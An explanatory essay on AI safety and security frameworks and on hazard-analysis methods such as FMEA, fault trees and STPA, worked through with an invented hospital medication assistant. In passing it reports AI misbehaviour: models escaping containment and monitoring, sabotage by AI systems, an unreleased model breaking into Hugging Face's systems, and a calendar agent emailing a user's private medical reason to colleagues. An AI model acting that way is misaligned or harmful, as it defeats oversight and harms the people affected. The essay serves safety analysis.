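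The legal document sets a much lower bar for severity. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An accident that killed 60 people would meet that definition but fall far short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. The 5,000 separate overdoses would injure many more people but would not meet the definition, because they are not a single incident. OpenAI's definition of loss of control is also broader, because it includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and so covers some harm that a model does without being told to.

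Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as those that threaten human existence or destabilize global systems. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in positions of trust, and the automation of research. A model reaches the automation threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably partly because of automation.

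The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the February 2026 rewrite dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations from the list. He suspects Anthropic dropped cyber operations because its models would have crossed any threshold. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that it deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

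For most people, the usage policy is therefore the more relevant document. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, changes that Anthropic announced for November 2026 require a person with authority to review and change Claude's recommendations in high-risk health, legal and financial uses. The invented hospital would already comply, since a doctor approves or rejects every order. But that doctor misses one bad draft in ten, and five patients a year are hurt. The rule requires a safeguard, but someone still has to find the hazards and measure whether the safeguard catches them.

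### How the frameworks divide safety from security

The Preparedness Framework has separate lists of safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model, and security controls, and the combination OpenAI requires depends on the capability. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons must have security controls, plus safeguards against malicious users before outside release. A model that reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity must also have safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, because it might be able to break out of the systems that contain and monitor it. For self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls at the High level, though it says that by then it must also have made significant progress on its investments in safety research.

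OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework puts safety and security in different chapters. The safety chapter covers attempts to misuse a model as well as loss of control. The security chapter covers protecting OpenAI's own assets, such as customer data, training data and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). OpenAI also has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. This division is close to Khlaaf's, which depends on the direction of harm. Lin and colleagues would move deliberate misuse into the security chapter.

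Anthropic has moved towards considering misuse of its products and theft of its model weights together. In October 2024, its policy had a deployment standard, aimed at misuse, and a security standard, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). For chemical and biological weapons, the current policy recommends that a developer make one strong argument covering both misuse and theft. A practical reason to consider them together is that a thief who has the weights can run the model without the product's filters. An assessor who considers both would have to ask whether each safeguard withstands an attacker, much as Qi and colleagues recommend.

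Combining the routes doesn't by itself widen the range of harms considered. The weapons argument is about people with bad intentions, and the sabotage argument is about AI systems that undermine the people who rely on them. Neither covers ordinary mistakes by a model doing its job.

### Whether a capability threshold measures safety

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accused AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and their main concern is military use. They object that a capability test doesn't measure a hazard. Such a test shows what a model can do, or help somebody do, across many possible uses, whereas a hazard analysis concerns one system in one setting.

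Khlaaf and Myers West also object to AI companies setting the risk thresholds for their own models. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only estimate the risk, and the public and its institutions should decide how much of it to accept. AI companies currently do both. Khlaaf and Myers West consider this dangerous even when the companies' estimates are good, because the people who decide how many deaths are acceptable also profit from the product.

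Their complaint that companies promised to avoid "catastrophe" without defining it is now partly out of date, because OpenAI publishes figures for deaths and damage. But those figures only describe severity. OpenAI defines its risk tiers by what a model can do and doesn't state how probable a 50-death incident would have to be for it to withhold the model. The military risk grid uses both severity and probability. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense and leaves legal definitions to separate documents.

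Capability thresholds are useful where there is no record of accidents to count. If a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, releasing it won't increase that risk, whatever the setting. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that adapting systematic safety thinking to capability evaluations can be constructive. How well thresholds work depends on whether a low score can be trusted. OpenAI says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may improve the same model's performance. A low score is therefore reassuring only if it is far enough below the threshold to leave room for those improvements.

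OpenAI also promises to document why it accepts a risk and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. This is closer to traditional safety practice. For example, the hospital could record that its estimate of five harmful orders assumes that 1 patient in 20 has poor kidneys. A move to the kidney ward would then require a new assessment.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue against accepting an AI system just because it does no worse than the average human. They say AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. The hospital's comparison with unaided doctors, which ISO/IEC would allow, can hide a higher risk to some patients because it uses total injuries. Suppose the unaided doctors would injure 8 patients a year, only one of whom has poor kidneys, while the assistant injures 5, all of whom have poor kidneys. Total injuries fall, but kidney patients are five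 times as likely to be injured. The comparison is still useful to the hospital's managers if they also look at who is hurt and how.

Other critics are more concerned with whether the promises bind anyone than with method. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that the sections on safeguards mostly don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. Thezvi similarly objects that Anthropic itself decides whether it has made the good argument it promises.

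Anthropic concedes part of this in its policy, noting that developers may differ widely over what good risk assessment is and that third parties should ideally judge whether the arguments are adequate. It also no longer commits to following its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Under a related provision, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

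The argument about competition may hold for the total risk from all developers. It is less useful for assessing one system, because a hospital's patients are no safer when another hospital uses a worse assistant. A comparison with competitors can inform the decision to accept a risk, but it doesn't lower the estimate of that risk.

### The renamed institutes

Governments have also changed how they describe this work. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year.

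The British institute changed its focus as well as its name. According to *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published that week by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, the institute would now focus on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech were explicitly outside its remit. The group attributed the change to governments increasingly treating technology as a source of national power, and to some people associating "AI safety" with emotional harm, a partisan subject in the United States. This is an outsider's interpretation of the government's motives.

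A remit limited to harms with a perpetrator draws the same line, based on intent, as Lin and colleagues do. It excludes the kidney hazard and the accidents that worried the Center for AI Policy, in which a model malfunctions while helping to run a water system, an electricity grid or a financial market. The Center compared this exclusion to worrying only about who is flying an aircraft and ignoring whether the aircraft is safe. It didn't object to the word "security" itself, and advised American policymakers not to waste time on names as long as their own institute covered both misuse and technical faults.

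One possible defence is that a small institute can specialize if other bodies cover the rest. For example, NHS England's standards already apply to health IT, so a security institute doesn't need to check dosing tables for errors. This defence is weaker for a general-purpose model used in many fields, because each regulator oversees only the uses in its own field. The Center for AI Policy was also judging an announcement, and the tests an institute runs may differ from its announced remit.

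Khlaaf and Myers West add that putting security ahead of safety can damage security itself. A model that can't keep personal information out of its answers has a safety problem, which becomes a national security problem if an adversary uses that information for surveillance or to choose targets. They extend their criticism of capability evaluations to the British institute and to Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate such models for military use. They say traditional military safety procedures would easily have exposed the risks. Checking that claim would require applying both approaches to the same system and comparing the results.

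### What the companies report doing

A framework sets out what a company has promised, while company reviews and practitioner surveys record what people say they did. None of these is evidence that fewer people were injured, but a company's account of its own lapses shows where the promises were hard to keep.

In October 2024, about a year after its policy took effect, Anthropic published an account of where it had fallen short. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The evaluations in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed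 work. The three-day delay probably didn't affect safety. Leaving out the techniques is more serious because it could make a dangerous model look weaker than it is. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated the model's abilities, but it was reviewing its own work.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Although the policy had set the threshold in advance, staff still had to use their judgement to decide whether the model had crossed it.

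The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model with "Critical" cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level. A different unreleased model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended much of its research related to Astra and cybersecurity until the work could meet a tougher standard. This was not a complete halt, but OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI reached that conclusion on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, which describes stronger safeguards for the model's release.

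Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the framework's thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify Astra. A rewrite at that point could fix unworkable rules or relax burdensome ones. To tell which, outsiders will have to compare the old and new thresholds and safeguards line by line.

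Outsiders also cannot easily tell who does the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. OpenAI's framework names an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, company leaders who can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee that oversees their decisions. All of them depend on someone first running the tests and looking for ways a model could cause harm.

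## Hazard analyses carried out on AI systems

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power search for hazards with written procedures, so that the result doesn't depend only on what people happen to think of. The best known are FMEA, FTA and STPA, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts. Researchers have tried FMEA and STPA on real AI systems. The invented hospital could use any of the three on its medication assistant, and its scores and rates below are again invented.

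### FMEA

An FMEA team goes through the components of a system, or the steps of a process, and works out how each could go wrong. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the procedure like this:

1. List everything the component or process has to do.
2. For each function, list the failure modes, meaning the ways it could go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
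4. Identify the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that could reveal the failure and score detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means that people are least likely to notice.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.

The priority number is therefore severity × occurrence × detection, and it runs from 1 to 1,000. The team usually starts with the highest numbers. For the hospital's assistant, the first entries might look like this:

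| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Picks up an old weight | Dose somewhat too strong or too weak | 5 | 4 | 6 | 120 |
| Show the draft | Draft appears late | Treatment starts a little late | 3 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Look up the dose | Reads micrograms as milligrams | Dose a thousand times too strong, probably fatal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

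The fatal error comes last, below a small delay, because it is rare and easy to spot. The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 10 isn't twice as bad as a 5, and multiplying them can produce an indefensible order. A careful team would also consider severity separately.

The FMEA table doesn't list the missing kidney column in the hospital's dose table. FMEA can find this hazard only if somebody has described the lookup's function in terms of the patient. If the function is to "return the dose in the hospital's table", the lookup hasn't failed when it returns the usual dose for a patient with poor kidneys. If the function is to "return a dose that is safe for this patient", the same event is a failure mode, and scores of 9, 5 and 7 would give it a risk priority number of 315, the highest on the list.

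Like Leveson, Khlaaf objects that FMEA looks only at components. Rismani and colleagues avoided part of this problem by analysing steps of work instead of the inside of a model. They studied text-to-image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. After interviewing eight developers and evaluators and holding workshops with 15 artists, they ran three FMEAs. They listed 22 failure modes for the preparation of training data, 14 for the combination of a generator with its safety filters, and 11 for a filmmaker's use of the product.

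A filter can also fail by removing too much. In one of their entries, a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data also removes new English words, or words used mainly by particular social groups. Artists from those groups might then be unable to get pictures of things they have words for. The researchers hadn't seen this failure discussed for image generators, and they found it without details of any particular model. Many of their entries concern picture quality or representation and wouldn't injure anyone, so the list covers more than safety in the ISO/IEC sense.

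### Fault trees

In fault tree analysis, analysts choose an unwanted "top event" and work back through the events that could cause it until they reach causes they don't need to break down further. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) explains the method for the instrumentation and control equipment of nuclear plants. Analysts define the purpose, the top event and the scope, then build the tree. They then work out which combinations of causes are enough to produce the top event, collect failure data, calculate the top event's probability and interpret the result.

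Fault trees mainly use two symbols, the AND gate and the OR gate. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if any one of them does. In Teikari's example, two pumps feed a tank and either can supply enough water. The supply fails only if both pumps fail, so an AND gate joins the two pump failures. Each pump has four possible causes of failure, joined by an OR gate. Any cause from the first pump combined with any cause from the second stops the water, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that bring about the top event.

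The top event in the hospital's fault tree is that an approved order injures a patient. An AND gate sits below it, because the assistant has to produce a harmful draft and the doctor has to miss it. A harmful draft could come from the missing kidney column, a misread unit or an intruder's change to the table. The doctor could miss it because of haste, trust in the assistant or a screen that doesn't show the kidney result. Each pairing of a cause with a reason for missing it is a minimal cut set, so there are nine. A tree like this can include an attack alongside ordinary mistakes, so the safety and security teams could share it.

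For the kidney hazard, the earlier figures put the assistant's rate of harmful errors, before the doctor's check, at 1/20 × 1/25 × 1/2, or 1 in 1,000. The doctor misses 1 in 10:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

At 50,000 orders a year, that is the familiar 5 injured patients. Now suppose that after a year of mostly good drafts, the doctors come to trust the assistant and miss half of the harmful ones:

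1/1,000 × 1/2 = 5/10,000

The hospital should now expect 25 injured patients a year, even though the assistant has not changed and a test of its accuracy would still give 1 in 1,000.

Teikari points out that multiplying in this way assumes the events are independent. The hospital needs the chance that a doctor misses this particular error when a draft contains it. If managers measured the 1 in 10 figure by planting assorted mistakes, including thousandfold doses that anyone would notice, it would be too low for a kidney overdose that looks like an ordinary prescription.

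One event can also make both safeguards fail. Suppose the hospital adds kidney function to the dosing table, and a computer fault at the laboratory then hides the latest kidney results. The assistant calculates the dose from an old result, and the doctor checks the draft against the same one. An analyst who drew the two failures as separate branches and multiplied their probabilities would badly underestimate the risk.

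When analysts don't know the probabilities, Teikari has them skip the data and the calculation and use the tree only to show how a failure might happen. He gives software as an example. For the hospital, a tree without probabilities would still show that the doctor's check is the only safeguard against a harmful draft reaching the patient.

### STPA

Nancy Leveson, whose examples of a chemical plant and a ferry illustrated the difference between reliability and safety, developed STPA for systems in which accidents can happen without anything breaking. Its analysts study what each person or component controls, and what information they use to control it. They don't estimate likelihoods, and *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, describes STPA as a worst-case analysis.

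The first task is to name the losses. In Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, a loss is a violation of something that a stakeholder values. The hospital might name two:

- **L1:** a patient dies or suffers an injury.
- **L2:** a patient goes without treatment they need.

Next come the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions:

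- **H1:** an active order exceeds what the patient can tolerate.
- **H2:** a patient who needs a drug has no active order for it.

Analysts derive a safety constraint by negating a hazard. For example, H1 becomes the rule that no active order may exceed what the patient can tolerate.

The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands go down and information comes back up. The hospital's managers decide how many drafts a doctor must review each hour. Pharmacists maintain the dosing table. The assistant proposes an order, the doctor approves or rejects it, and a nurse gives the drug. Laboratory results and the nurse's observations go back to the doctor. In the invented hospital, no information about injured patients goes back to the pharmacists, so they cannot learn that the table is wrong.

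For every command in the diagram, the analysts now look for circumstances that would make it unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, gives the usual four types of unsafe control action. This is how they apply to the doctor's approval:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | The doctor leaves an urgent antibiotic unapproved | H2 |
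| The command itself causes the hazard | The doctor approves the usual dose for a patient with poor kidneys | H1 |
| The timing or order is wrong | The doctor approves a dose before the morning's kidney result arrives | H1 |
| The duration is wrong | A repeat order continues after the patient's kidneys get worse | H1 |

The last task is to write loss scenarios, which explain why somebody would take each unsafe action. One scenario for the approval that comes too early assumes that the hospital has already corrected its dosing table. At 7:00 the assistant drafts an order using the latest kidney result in the record, which is from the day before. At 7:10 the doctor checks the draft against that result and approves it. At 7:20 the laboratory files a new result, on schedule, showing that the patient's kidneys are failing. The patient then gets an overdose.

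No component has failed here. The assistant used the newest available data, the laboratory was on time, and the doctor made the right decision given that information. Separate tests of the three would find nothing wrong. The remedy is a new requirement, such as having a program recheck every active order whenever a kidney result arrives. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the same problem in AI systems generally, where every part of a control loop may operate properly and the result can still be an unsafe command and a loss.

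Another scenario explains why the doctors miss half of the harmful drafts. Managers see that doctors reject very few drafts, conclude that the checks are easy, and raise the number each doctor must review. The doctors then have less time for each draft and reject even fewer, which the managers take as further evidence that the checks are easy. A fault tree analyst could enter the resulting 1 in 2 chance of missing a harmful draft as a probability, but the STPA diagram also shows who could change it and what they would need to know.

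### Overtrust, late requirements and a leaked appointment

The published case closest to the hospital's is a warning system under development in the Netherlands. It estimates whether a premature baby is developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, so that doctors can order tests early. Rismani and colleagues found that the model could pass an audit of the model alone, and a baby could still die because a clinician trusted an imperfect alert too much or misread it. In this hazard, no component fails in the usual sense, because such a model is expected to be wrong sometimes.

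They also found that the alert's place in the control structure could change. Doctors are in control of an alert they are allowed to ignore, but if the hospital requires them to act on every alert, the software in effect controls them, even if the manual still describes it as decision support. The same would be true at the invented hospital if its managers made doctors justify each rejection in writing.

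The other cases were text-to-image generators and an insulin-dosing system in Canada that adjusts a diabetic patient's dose without a human in between. The insulin analysis identified a scenario in which the pump doesn't release the required dose, so STPA can uncover component failures as well as hazards that arise when every component works. In one group of loss scenarios across the cases, developers retrain or update a model, or people put it to wider use, and the existing safeguards no longer fit. These scenarios are unusual for STPA, which usually deals with systems whose capabilities stay fixed.

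That problem is larger for the most capable general models, to which analysts have only recently begun applying STPA, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). One constraint in that analysis is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Checking this constraint requires knowing what the model can do, which developers can only partly establish by testing.

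Some of the unsafe actions that analysts have found are ordinary office problems. In their earlier study of image generators, Rismani and colleagues used STPA to list 47 unsafe control actions. In one of them, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements sends its filtering rules to the product team too late for anyone to build the filter. Someone testing the finished product might notice the harmful pictures but couldn't see that the rules had arrived late. The lead author spent about 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each of the three stages. That is little time for a list of this kind, though it excludes the interviews and workshops.

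Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied an adapted STPA to an agent, a model that takes actions through software tools. The agent manages a calendar and has tools to list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and sends colleagues an email that explains why. No attacker is involved, and all three tools work correctly. Whether the model failed depends on whether anyone had told it to leave out private reasons.

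The researchers began with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. A late notice is also a loss, because the other people at the meeting value timely news. The researchers derived two requirements from these losses: notices must not contain private reasons unless the user agrees, and every change must lead to a prompt notice. They turned these requirements into rules that a separate program could enforce. Under the first rule, the details of an event are private from anyone who isn't attending it, and no email may contain information that is private from its recipient. The program would block the leak without recognising that an appointment is embarrassing.

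Doshi and colleagues checked the idea on a formal model of the agent, using software that explores every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the software quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This result is stronger than most hazard analyses offer, but it applies only to the formal model. They had not yet built the program to enforce the rules in a working agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If somebody marks a private event as public, the rules won't stop the agent from sharing it.

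Language models now help engineers write hazard analyses, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of one such tool, covering the model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. If the hospital used a similar tool, any of these could leave a gap in its list of hazards that nobody would think to look for.

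### Hazard tables with ratings

None of these STPA studies compares how serious the hazards are. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, used the older method of rating each hazard on a grid. They built the framework at OpenAI for Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. The paper that introduced Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), already contained a hazard analysis, published partly to encourage others to do the same.

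The team tested Codex's abilities before looking for hazards because, unlike assessors of traditional equipment, they could not assume they roughly knew what the system did. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but had difficulty with four or more, and it failed to write correct code for several processes running at once.

For severity, the team adapted the categories of MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard. "Catastrophic" still covers death and permanent total disability. "Critical" now includes manipulation, radicalization and discrimination that could put several people in hospital, as well as errors with serious consequences for many people. The team also attached a decision to every cell of the grid:

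| Cells | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem at once |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: senior managers accept or reject the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable after a management review |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review |

If the overdose can kill, the hospital's kidney hazard is 1D per order and 1A per year. Under these rules, the managers could accept the risk if their assessors count by the order, but would have to stop using the assistant if the assessors count by the year.

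In one of the sample entries for Codex, the model continues a programmer's buggy code with more bugs, which could compromise the security and privacy of people who use the finished software. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B and expected code-checking tools, targeted training and better documentation to lower it to 2C. This would move the hazard from "stop operations" to a decision for senior managers. They expected the same change for an entry on biased code.

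The other sample entry concerns malicious people using Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems. The team rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. After limits on how much code a user can generate, the rating becomes 3E, which is less severe but equally likely. This change is odd, because such limits would plausibly make an attack less likely, but it's hard to see why they would make it less deadly. The likelihood was already in the lowest row, so the grid could not show a further reduction. The team also warned that this risk might grow as the model improved. Coding models have since become far more capable, so the E rating could not be reused today.

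The team also listed a hazard it called "falling asleep at the wheel", in which programmers trust the model's output and miss details they would have caught when working by hand. The hospital example involved the same problem, with a doctor who trusted the system too much.

Khlaaf later criticized this framework, her own, because its hazard headings were too general to guide a search. Her 2023 paper keeps the headings as a preliminary breakdown and adds a column for each heading of the operational design domain. The assessor has to consider all the added columns for every hazard. For the skin-cancer classifier described earlier, these columns are human health, end user, training data, race and data. She rates the hazard 2B, which would be unacceptable under the Codex rules. The columns for safeguards and the new rating are blank because she presents the table as a template.

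Another of her rows shows how the extra columns can help. It covers workers who label hateful material to train a model and who may develop lasting mental illness as a result. Someone who studied only the model's outputs would miss these workers, whereas an assessor who must fill in a column for the people involved, including those who prepare the data, has to consider them.

### Boundaries, guesses and missing comparisons

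The headings also show why general-purpose models are hard to analyse. Khlaaf lists 17 sample fields of application and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 pairs to consider before adding users, interfaces or assets. If the assessment covers only one field, as the hospital's does, 19 pairs remain. Someone assessing a general-purpose model can't narrow the assessment this way, and new uses will keep appearing after it is done.

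Other researchers had the same difficulty and also narrowed the use they analysed. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one task because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent that does everything. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for analysing an image generator, so they analysed its use to make a particular storyboard. This is sensible, but it means that the most convincing analyses are of systems with a limited job. A company that sells a general model could analyse some uses and tell customers which ones it covered. Customers would have to analyse the other uses themselves, and they know their own setting but usually know much less about the model.

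The likelihood estimates are even weaker. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that quantitative data weren't always available for Codex and used verbal categories. Khlaaf's 2023 paper puts the determination of likelihoods outside its scope, so the B in the classifier's 2B is only an illustration. Nobody can estimate likelihoods for a new model precisely enough to distinguish 1 in 90 from 1 in 110, yet that difference can change the decision. In the example bands given earlier, B and C meet at 1 in 100, so for a critical hazard, an assessor who guesses 1 in 90 has to stop operations, while one who guesses 1 in 110 refers the matter to senior managers.

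STPA analysts avoid this problem by leaving likelihoods out, but then somebody else has to decide which of several dozen unsafe actions to deal with first. The results also depend on the analyst. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can choose which people and institutions to include in the diagram, and so may leave some out. They suggest having several different analysts work on the same system and comparing their lists.

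Developers of the most capable models may not be using any of these methods. Mylius read the safety frameworks that several of them had published by 2025 and found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. The companies may do more than they publish, but an outsider reading a framework can't tell whether a hazard is missing because the company ruled it out or because nobody raised it.

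Mylius applied STPA to an AI system and concluded that it can identify causes of harm that an unstructured search may miss. He recommends it as a supplement to capability thresholds and model tests, and he doesn't claim that only STPA could have found those causes. His study has the same weakness as nearly all the others here: its author chose the method, applied it to one system and judged the result. Nobody gave the same system to a second team with a different method or no method, and an attentive pharmacist might have noticed the kidney problem without a formal method.

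The lists are also hard to check against reality. Rismani and colleagues note that they were predicting failures that hadn't happened yet, so they compared their results with the published literature. A match shows that an analyst can rediscover a known hazard, but a new one, such as the filter that removes new words, has no match and could be a real discovery or a false alarm. A better check is to give several teams the same system, preferably one whose hazards are already known from accidents, and compare what they find.

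## Experiments that compare hazard analysis methods

Several groups of researchers have given the same system to different analysts and compared the results. Their experiments provide evidence on whether one method finds more hazards than another, and whether two teams that use the same method agree. Early comparisons favoured STPA. In one, analysts using STPA found 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official documents for an air traffic procedure. But Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that the people who had compared STPA with older methods such as FMEA had also helped to develop STPA.

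### Three methods in a classroom

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared FTA, FMEA and STPA by having 21 students at the University of Stuttgart use them. They randomly assigned the students to three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system, so a strong group couldn't improve the results of just one method.

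| System | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Group A | Group C | Group B |

Only five of the students had any background in safety analysis. The students got two hours of training in each method and then two hours to do the analysis. Each group then handed in one list of safety requirements for the system's software, so there were nine lists, three for each method.

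| Mean result | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA did best on effectiveness, with p = 0.001 against FTA and p = 0.021 against FMEA. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equal, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. FMEA also did better than FTA, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.044).

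FTA did best on "efficiency" only in the sense that its users finished soonest. Dividing the mean shares by the mean times gives about 23% of the requirements per hour for the STPA groups, 21% for the FMEA groups and 16% for the FTA groups. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more in a longer session.

The effectiveness score is harder to interpret. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call its first part "recall", which normally means the share of the real items that somebody found. They had no list of the real requirements, so they divided by everything the students had reported:

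recall of a method = requirements reported with that method ÷ requirements reported with all three methods

The three mean scores add up to 1, which suggests that the researchers didn't merge duplicate requirements. If they had, a requirement reported with two methods would have counted towards both scores and pushed the sum above 1. The only other explanation is that the groups never reported the same requirement, which is hard to believe. A group could also raise its score by splitting one requirement into two, and trivial requirements count as much as vital ones.

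The second part of the score, the share of types, is harder to inflate. But the researchers took some of their types from *Engineering a Safer World* by Leveson, who developed STPA. One of the types is missing feedback, which analysts using STPA are supposed to look for. A classification based on broken components might have narrowed the gap.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also contradict themselves about how applicable the students found each method. They report no significant difference in the abstract, but in the results the students rated STPA more applicable than FMEA (medians of 4 and 3 out of 5, p = 0.003). The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

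The experiment is decent evidence that beginners given two hours write longer and more varied lists with STPA. It is weaker evidence about experts, who may already know what a given method tends to miss.

### One car system, two analysts

Sulaman and colleagues used experienced analysts, but only one for each method. They studied a forward collision avoidance system, which detects an obstacle ahead of a car, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA. Beer, who had 20 years of industry experience, then applied FMEA without looking at Sulaman's results. By their own rough estimate, the two analyses took about the same time.

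STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. The researchers' diagram shows 13 hazards found by both methods, 9 only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA, but their detailed list has 11 found only by STPA. The numbers differ because two of the broader STPA hazards each match two narrower FMEA ones, so there are 13 shared hazards on the FMEA list but only 11 on the STPA list. Using 11 as the shared count also gives a total of 30 (11 shared + 11 only from STPA + 8 only from FMEA).

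Each analyst missed important hazards. The STPA results don't include Beer's highest-rated hazard, a software defect that stops the car from switching from automatic to manual braking, or his entry for an attacker who imitates one of the car's measuring devices. Sulaman found three hazards in which a false signal makes the car brake for no reason, and none of them are in the FMEA results. All three have the same effect on the road, so another analyst might have listed them as one, which would have put STPA's total below FMEA's.

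The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. Here, FMEA found 11 of STPA's 22 hazards, or half. If it found half of all the hazards, then its 19 (by the broad count) imply a total of 38. The two analysts found 30 between them, so both missed 8. This assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both analysts probably found the obvious ones, which would make the true number of missed hazards higher.

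Both analyses may have missed hazards caused by human error, since neither lists any. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves too little human input to have many such hazards. But a driver who has come to rely on the automatic brake seems an obvious counterpart to the doctor in the invented hospital who has come to trust the drafts.

The study can't separate the effects of the methods from those of the people using them. Beer might have found different hazards from Sulaman even if both had used STPA, and the researchers cite earlier work that makes such disagreement seem likely. This matters less to a hospital than to a scientist. If a pharmacist did an FMEA of the medication assistant and an engineer did an STPA, the combined list would probably be longer than either one, whether the differences came from the methods or the people, though the hospital would have to pay for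 both analyses.

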